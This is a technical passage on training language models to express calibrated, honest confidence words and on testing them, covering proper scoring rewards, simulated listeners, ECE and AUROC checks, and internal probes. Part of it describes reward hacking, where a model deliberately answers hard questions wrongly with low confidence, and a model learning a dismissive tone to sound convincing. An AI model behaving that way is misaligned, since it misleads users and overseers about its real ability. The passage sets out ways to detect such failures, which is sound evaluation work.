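For any m between 0 and 1, this works like a strictly proper table for two words, with a threshold between 50% and 100%. At m = 0.5, the threshold is 67%. But the ranking doesn't specify m, and DPO uses only the order, so the designer doesn't control the threshold. The reward also can't distinguish 70% from 95% if the listener should accept both answers.

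The next table shows results with the simulated listener. AUROC and ECE use the listener's probability of accepting a response as the confidence. The third column shows a comparison model trained to prefer right answers without regard to the listener.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, LACIE | ECE before | ECE, LACIE | No answer before | No answer, LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
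| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.8% | 25.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 13.2% | 35.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 12.9% | 32.8% |

The trained models declined to answer much more often, although the training data contained no examples of declining. They mostly declined questions that the original model tended to get wrong. The ECE excludes these responses, so it covers fewer questions after training than before.

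Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B with people, after excluding questions whose answers the participants already knew. Out of almost 80 responses from each model, participants accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one. They accepted 31 right answers from the original and 30 from the trained one. Which answers people accept is the outcome that matters most to users, but the test had only five participants.

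On TruthfulQA, which wasn't part of the training, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, compared with 39% for the model trained on correctness alone. The share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%. The model also learned to use a dismissive tone to sound convincing. For example, when asked when the attack on Pearl Harbor happened, it replied "December", claimed 100% confidence and added "Duh".

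### How far a simulated reader can stand in for people

Both methods train against a language model's interpretation of confidence. Tests with people suggest that the models didn't just learn to exploit the simulated reader. But many of the confidence statements in Band and colleagues' experiment were percentages, which leave little room for different interpretations. The researchers note that their results don't establish how closely people and models agree on vaguer phrases.

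LACIE provides some evidence that a simulated listener and people can respond differently. After Mistral-7B's training, the simulated listener accepted only 55% of the model's right answers, down from 76%, which made the model look too timid. People accepted 81%, down from 84%. A designer who relied on the simulated listener would have seen a problem that people hardly noticed, and it seems just as possible that a simulated listener would miss a problem that people do notice.

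Simulated readers also don't solve the conflict with human preferences. If the total reward includes a preference score that favors assured wording, the threshold for using that wording still moves by d/w. For a reader who takes "likely" as 70% and "highly likely" as 90%, the logarithmic score gives the step between them a weight (w) of 1.35, so a preference (d) of 0.1 for "highly likely" lowers its threshold by about 7 percentage points. Hiding the confidence from the reward model is harder with simulated readers because the confidence may be spread across the whole paragraph.

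When the confidence words come from a fixed list, a designer can score them without a simulated listener. A listener like the one in LACIE could instead check the rest of the response for an assured tone that the reward model has encouraged. The program would remove the answer and the confidence word, and the listener would judge what remains. If it accepts some responses marked "about even" as readily as those marked "highly likely", their wording probably contradicts the confidence word.

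## Testing whether the trained model's words are honest

Rewarding honest confidence words doesn't guarantee that the trained model will use them honestly, so the designer needs a separate test. It should use questions the model hasn't trained on and the version of the model that users will get. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* finds that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration after changes such as quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory.

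### How often each word is right

The first step is to group the answers by confidence word and calculate the share that are right. If n answers carry a word and a share a of them is right, the standard error of that share is

√(a(1 − a) ÷ n)

If 80% of 200 answers are correct, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. The true accuracy is probably between about 74% and 86%, two standard errors either way. The next table gives the standard error at other accuracies and the number of answers needed to narrow the interval to 5 or 2 points either way.

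| Accuracy | Standard error with 200 answers | Answers for ±5 points | Answers for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 points | 400 | 2,500 |
| 70% | 3.2 points | 336 | 2,100 |
| 80% | 2.8 points | 256 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 2.1 points | 144 | 900 |
| 97% | 1.2 points | – | 291 |

The standard error formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 100%. If all 200 answers marked "almost certain" are right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model with an error rate of 1.5% would still have a 5% chance of producing that result. Showing that answers marked with a given word are right at least 99% of the time takes about 300 answers without an error.

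Measuring the accuracy of a confidence word that the model rarely uses takes a much larger test. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained a 13-billion-parameter model to use nine expressions of confidence and tested it on 932 questions. It used "certain" for only 1.8% of them, or about 17 answers. If 80% of those answers were correct, the standard error would be almost 10 percentage points. Adding questions from the same source would reduce this error, but adding only easy ones would artificially raise the word's accuracy.

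Sampling several answers to each question is easier than finding new questions, but it adds less information because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If 200 answers come from 20 questions with ten answers each, and the correlation in correctness between answers to the same question is 0.8, they are worth only 200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 24 independent answers. The standard error for a measured accuracy of 80% is then about 8 points. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions. It draws a new set of questions at random from the test set 5,000 times, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the results vary.

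A word can also have the right accuracy on average and still mislead users. If "likely" means 60–80%, a model could use it for equal numbers of history answers, which are right 50% of the time, and geography answers, which are right 90%. The combined accuracy would be 70%, although neither subject falls within the range. The designer should therefore repeat the calculation for each subject, at least for the words users rely on most.

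### Whether the words separate right answers from wrong ones

The next check is whether accuracy rises from each confidence word to the next stronger one. With 200 answers for each of two neighboring words, a difference between 70% and 80% is 2.3 standard errors, so the test can usually detect it. AUROC summarizes how well the whole list of words separates correct answers from wrong ones.

The designer should also count how often the model uses each word, because some models use only a small part of the scale they are given. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), Gemma 4 31B reported its confidence from 0 to 100 on difficult multiple-choice questions, and over 98% of its reports were 100. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) found that models' reports collapsed to two values, and that answers with the higher value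 were wrong about as often as those with the lower one.

An AUROC over all answers mixes two abilities: recognizing which questions are hard, and recognizing which of several answers to the same question is right. Xi and colleagues separated them by also computing AUROC within each question that had both right and wrong answers. They tested a probe, a small classifier that estimates correctness from a model's internal activity. Its within-question AUROC was only about 0.65, which is 0.07 to 0.24 below its overall AUROC, depending on the question set. Confidence words with this pattern would help users decide which answers to check, but would be much less useful to someone who asks the same question five times and keeps the most confidently worded answer.

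### The average reward under the table

The third step is to compute the average reward on the test set, using the same table as in training but leaving out any correctness bonus. This catches failures that ECE misses. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time on half of the questions and 90% of the time on the other half. Its ECE is zero if it calls all its answers "likely", defined as 70%, and also if it calls the first half "about even" and the second half "highly likely", defined as 50% and 90%. In the five-word table with thresholds at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, always saying "likely" earns an average reward of 0.90, while using the two separate words earns 1.00.

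The average reward is easier to interpret alongside two reference values. The first is the highest average reward the model could get by using the same confidence word for every answer. The second is the average reward it would get if each confidence word were replaced, everywhere it appears, with the word that earns the most on average at the original word's measured accuracy. The next table shows these values for 1,000 hypothetical answers from an overconfident model.

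| Word | Answers | Right | Average reward | With the best word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 100 | 30% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| About even | 200 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Likely | 300 | 70% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Highly likely | 400 | 76% | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| All | 1,000 | 64.4% | 0.776 | 0.792 |

Calling every answer "likely" would earn an average reward of 0.732. The information in the model's words could add 0.060, but its misuse of "highly likely" loses 0.016 of that gain. If a model's average reward is lower than a constant word would earn, users would be better off if it used that word for every answer.

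These differences are also better than the average reward for comparing two models. In this table, honest reports earn more when answers are more accurate, so a model can get a higher average just by answering better.

The last column could be used to correct the displayed words without changing the model, for example by showing "likely" whenever the model writes "highly likely", but such a correction may work poorly on other kinds of questions. Xi and colleagues tested a similar correction on Qwen3-14B's percentages. They fitted it on the trivia set TriviaQA, where it lowered the ECE from 0.178 to 0.013. On three other sets of factual questions, the same correction lowered the average ECE from 0.542 to 0.274, which is still far too high.

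### Looking for deliberate failure

A model that deliberately answers hard questions wrongly and calls those answers "highly unlikely" would pass the accuracy check. Some rewards encourage this behavior, a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Under a plain Brier penalty, for example, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets the best possible reward.

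To detect whether the trained model fails questions on purpose, the designer needs a comparison model that started from the same model and trained on the same questions, but with a reward for correctness alone. Both models should be asked to state their confidence during the test, because Ma and colleagues found that this request alone can lower accuracy by 3 points. The designer then groups the questions by how often the starting model gets them right and compares the two trained models within each group. Grouping them by the trained model's own confidence words would hide the problem, because the questions it failed on purpose would all look hard.

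A small drop in overall accuracy can hide a large drop on the hardest questions. Suppose the comparison model gets 25% of the hardest fifth of the questions right, and the model trained with confidence rewards gets 5%. If the two models are equally accurate on the rest, their overall accuracy differs by only 4 points. With 300 questions in the hardest group, the 20-point gap in that group is about seven standard errors.

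An accuracy gap on hard questions doesn't prove that the model is failing deliberately, since learning to report confidence may have interfered with learning to answer. Asking the same questions again without requesting a confidence word can help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy recovers, the model could have answered correctly the first time.

### New subjects, new wording and longer conversations

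Evaluators should repeat all of these tests outside the training conditions. The most informative new subjects are those where the model's accuracy is very different from its accuracy in training. In tests by Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B got 73% right on TriviaQA and 7% on the harder SimpleQA. A model that learned in training only how often it is typically right would be badly overconfident on a set like SimpleQA.

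*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that stated confidence depends on how the request is phrased, yet most benchmarks use a single template. A designer can test the model on new wording by asking each question in several ways and counting how often the confidence word changes when the answer doesn't.

But stability means little without the earlier checks. Xi and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. The original model's confidence had a standard deviation of only 0.018 across orders, mainly because it stayed near 0.9 for almost every answer. After they trained the model to report the probe's estimates, the standard deviation rose to 0.036, but the ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.023.

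They also compared each final report with any confidence the model had expressed while reasoning. After training with ConfTuner, which scores every possible confidence number at once, the model mentioned a confidence level in its reasoning in about 22% of responses. In 28% of those, the final number differed from that level by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% for the original model. ConfTuner's training affects only the final number, and a reward that acts only on the confidence word could cause the same problem.

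In a longer conversation, the model may change its answer, or keep it after the user objects. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to the first answers of Qwen2.5-7B and left the probe unchanged as the conversation continued. The probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. A good result on first answers may therefore not apply to later ones, so the designer should grade the answer and its confidence word again at each turn. Objections that contain no evidence, such as "Are you sure?", are also useful in the test. If they weaken the model's confidence words equally for right and wrong answers, the model is responding to pressure instead of reassessing its answer.

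### What trained confidence tracks

Results often get worse on new subjects, and one recent experiment helps explain why. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, most with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The questions formed five sets and had either four or ten options. The researchers held out whole topics, such as philosophy or ophthalmology, for testing.

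The models answered without reasoning first, so the researchers could calculate two quantities exactly from the probabilities of the options:

- **Accuracy** is the probability that the model gives to the right option.
- **Consistency** measures how strongly the model favors one option, whether or not it is right. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one has all the probability.

If the model gives option i a probability qᵢ and there are M options, consistency is

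1 + (Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) ÷ ln M

Before training, the researchers asked the model for a percentage. For training, they added a probe that reads the model's final internal activity and outputs a number. They then adjusted both the probe and the model to reduce the squared error between this number and the model's original accuracy. The prediction came before any answer. On the held-out topics, the average correlation between prediction and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards, although part of this increase may be due to replacing a stated percentage with a probe.

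Whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency on new arithmetic questions, but 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency on new medical topics. The table shows the average difference between the two correlations for all ten models, where positive values mean that confidence followed accuracy more closely.

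| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Science and medicine | −0.14 |
| Science or medicine | All five sets | −0.13 |

The likely reason is how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The held-out arithmetic topic was easy multiplication, and the models had trained on harder multiplication and on easy addition and subtraction. The medical topics had less in common. Yax and colleagues measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to its nearest training questions. Confidence was closer to accuracy on the more similar questions and closer to consistency on the rest.

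The models also learned to follow consistency early in training. In science and medicine, they later learned their accuracy on individual training questions, but this didn't help them on new topics. Consistency still predicted confidence when the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, where the final option probabilities aren't yet available. The advantage for accuracy in arithmetic almost disappeared there.

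### Why confident, repeated errors go unflagged

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88. The model's accuracy on the question is 97% if the favored option is right and 1% if it is wrong. A confidence report based only on consistency is the same in both cases.

Under a proper reward, a model that bases its confidence words on how consistent its answers are learns the word that fits their average accuracy. If 85% of its highly consistent answers are right on the training subjects, the best word for all of them is "highly likely", and the model passes the accuracy check. On a subject full of popular misconceptions, perhaps only half of the highly consistent answers are right, but the model still calls them "highly likely" because they are just as consistent.

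Xi and colleagues found the same weakness in a different setting. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer in every order of the options, confidence remained high from every source they tested, with averages from 0.65 to 0.89. Their probe averaged 0.67.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a false belief learned from the training text can be as firm as a true one, so such errors may not be detectable from inside the model. Their evidence comes from fairly small models that didn't reason or see their own answers before judging them. Seeing the answer may help. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes had lower calibration error when they read a model's activity after it had solved the problem instead of before. But if the answer comes from a firmly held false belief, the model may still judge it correct.

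A designer can measure the problem by asking the model each question ten times, selecting the questions where it gives the same wrong answer at least nine times, and counting how many of those wrong answers come with one of the top two confidence words. If many do, more confidence training on the same questions probably won't help on other subjects. Sources outside the model, such as search results, seem more promising.

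### Calibration and honesty are different properties

Lin and colleagues call a model honest if its words communicate what it represents internally. A model can be calibrated or honest without being both.

Suppose a model answers half of its questions the same way each time it is asked and switches between several answers on the other half. If it calls all its answers "likely" and 70% are right, it is calibrated on average, but readers can't tell its firm answers from its guesses. A model that firmly represents a false answer as true and calls it "almost certain" is honest but badly calibrated.

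To test whether a model's confidence words are honest, researchers need a measure of its internal uncertainty. Many ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure how much its answers agree. They call the match between this agreement and the model's confidence words "faithfulness". Agreement only approximates the internal state, but measuring it doesn't require an answer key.

### Training words to match the model's consistency

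In Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a supervised method developed by Eikema and colleagues, the model answers each of 5,654 questions ten times. A program sets the confidence of each answer to the share of the other answers that don't contradict it. It then looks up the matching expression in a list based on the averages by Vogel and colleagues, where, for example, 55–70% is "likely" and anything above 90% is "certain". Another language model rewrites the answer to include the expression, and the original model trains on the results. No step uses information about whether the answers are right.

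Their measure of faithfulness compares how decisive each answer sounds, D, with its consistency, C. An answer with one claim scores

1 − |D − C|

The researchers average these scores within ten groups of answers with similar consistency, then average across the groups. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, because it scores well in the high-consistency groups and badly in the low-consistency ones. GPT-5 judged the decisiveness and contradictions. On 100 answers, its decisiveness ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the researchers' own.

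| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for uncertainty | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The largest model scored almost as well on two other question sets (0.76 and 0.77). Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points across the three sets. A different list of expressions gave 0.80, so the choice of words doesn't seem critical to faithfulness.

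The method can produce strange answers, though. The trained model used "impossible" for a third of its answers on the main test, where only 22% of its answers were right. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it sometimes replied, "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." The sentence may accurately reflect how rarely the model gives that answer, but it isn't much use as a reply. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model can still be confidently wrong.

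Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used rewards instead. The model writes a confidence number for every sentence, and its reward combines faithfulness with accuracy, calibration and correct formatting. It also predicts what share of its numbers will be close to the measured consistency. If the actual share is F and the prediction is P, the quality of this self-assessment is

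Z = 1 − (P − F)²

For responses with above-average faithfulness, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of the training signal by 1 + Z. Among these responses, training therefore favors those the model judged accurately.

After a short supervised stage, the models trained on 2,000 questions about well-known and obscure facts. The table shows average results on ten test sets, including mathematics and science. The researchers used a revised faithfulness measure, so the scores aren't exactly comparable with those above.

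| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.60 | 31% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning without Z | 0.77 | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning with Z | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without Z | 0.51 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with Z | 0.83 | 57% |

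Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with a prompt designed to improve faithfulness. Adding Z helped Qwen far more than Llama, mainly because ordinary reinforcement learning worked well for Qwen only on questions like those in training. With randomly chosen training examples, Qwen's faithfulness was 0.76 and its accuracy fell to 23%.

In this system, the model learns only the numbers. A separate language model turns them into words, so developers can change the wording for different users without retraining. Faithfulness stayed at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen after this rewriting. A designer who trains on confidence words directly doesn't need this step, since the answer already contains the word.

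### Comparing words with internal activity

Agreement among answers measures only behavior. Probes come closer to the internal state because they use the numbers inside the network while it works. Xi and colleagues fitted a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of these numbers, using 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They took the numbers from Qwen3-14B after it finished reasoning and just before it answered.

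| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The comparison favors the probe, because the researchers had trained the probe to predict correctness but hadn't trained the model's stated confidence. Still, the comparison shows that the network contained useful information that the model's stated confidence didn't reflect.

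A model can learn to express much of this information. Xi and colleagues took the model's own responses, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's average estimate for that question, and trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on the result. The trained model's average ECE on the three unfamiliar sets was 0.099, compared with 0.227 when they used the model's measured accuracy on each question instead. ConfTuner, which trains on right and wrong answers without a probe, had an average ECE of 0.125 and a higher AUROC (0.815 against 0.785). Training on outcomes can teach a model to express about as much of the information.

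Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied what untrained confidence reports represent. They found that accuracy and stated confidence correspond to almost perpendicular directions in a model's activity, so one carries little information about the other. When a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the two directions were partly opposed. Adjusting the activity so that the stated confidence matched the internal estimate of accuracy improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

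In Kumaran's experiments, eight models answered questions, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The rating predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe that read the model's activity right after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a similar probe for correctness reached 0.66. So before any confidence training, "highly likely" may mean something closer to "I would give this answer" than to "this answer is right". A designer could repeat this experiment before and after training to see whether the confidence words have come to track correctness more closely.

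Probes also need careful interpretation. Goel and colleagues planted a wrong intermediate result in multi-step arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98 but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. If a probe disagrees with a confidence word, the probe may be detecting something that has little to do with whether the answer is correct.

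### Honest report or prediction of the grade?

The best argument that a proper reward leads to honesty is that leaving information out of the confidence words lowers the reward. The model described earlier calls every answer "likely", though half its answers are right 50% of the time and the other half 90%. If its internal activity distinguishes the two halves, using that information would raise its average reward from 0.90 to 1.00. Training therefore favors any change that carries the information into the words. Once the reward reaches its maximum, a probe of the model's internal activity could not predict correctness better than the word does, unless the probe reads information that the network can't use.

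The designer can use a probe to measure how much the model's confidence words leave out. The probe uses the model's internal activity to estimate the chance that each test answer is right, and a program picks the word with the highest expected reward for that estimate. The designer then compares the average reward for these words with the average for the model's own. If the probe-based words score clearly higher, the model's activity contains information about its errors that its words don't express.

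Some direct evidence suggests that fine-tuning can make a model's stated confidence reflect its internal uncertainty. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuning brought Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence closer to the uncertainty it showed when answering the same questions separately. The internal activity behind its confidence reports also contained more information about that uncertainty after fine-tuning. Changing this activity changed the reports while largely preserving the answers, so the link seems causal. But this result isn't guaranteed in every model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a preregistered attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state how consistent its answers were. The attempt failed at first and worked only after later changes.

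The objection is that the reward never refers to the model's internal state, so an outside observer who predicted the grades equally well would get the same reward. Some experiments suggest that an outsider can predict them that well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were right better than Llama3-70B did. On this view, a trained model has learned which kinds of questions it tends to fail, as a teacher learns this about a student, and it uses confidence words to express that statistic instead of a belief. The results from Yax and colleagues on familiar questions fit this description well.

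Those comparisons are inconclusive because different models often fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) points out that a probe of one model can then predict another's errors just by recognizing hard questions. Predicting a model's errors from outside also doesn't show how the model produces its own reports. On unfamiliar questions, the models trained by Yax and colleagues relied more on their own consistency, which is closer to introspection.

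A grader's systematic mistakes can help show whether a model's confidence words are honest or only predict its grades. Suppose the grader in training rejected right answers written as fractions but accepted the same answers as decimals. An honest model would be equally confident in both forms, while a model that predicts grades would call the fractions "unlikely". A proper reward favors the second outcome, because it is highest when the word matches the chance of being marked right. To test for this, a designer can have people regrade the answers that the automatic grader is known to misjudge, and check whether the confidence words agree better with the people's grades or with the grader's.
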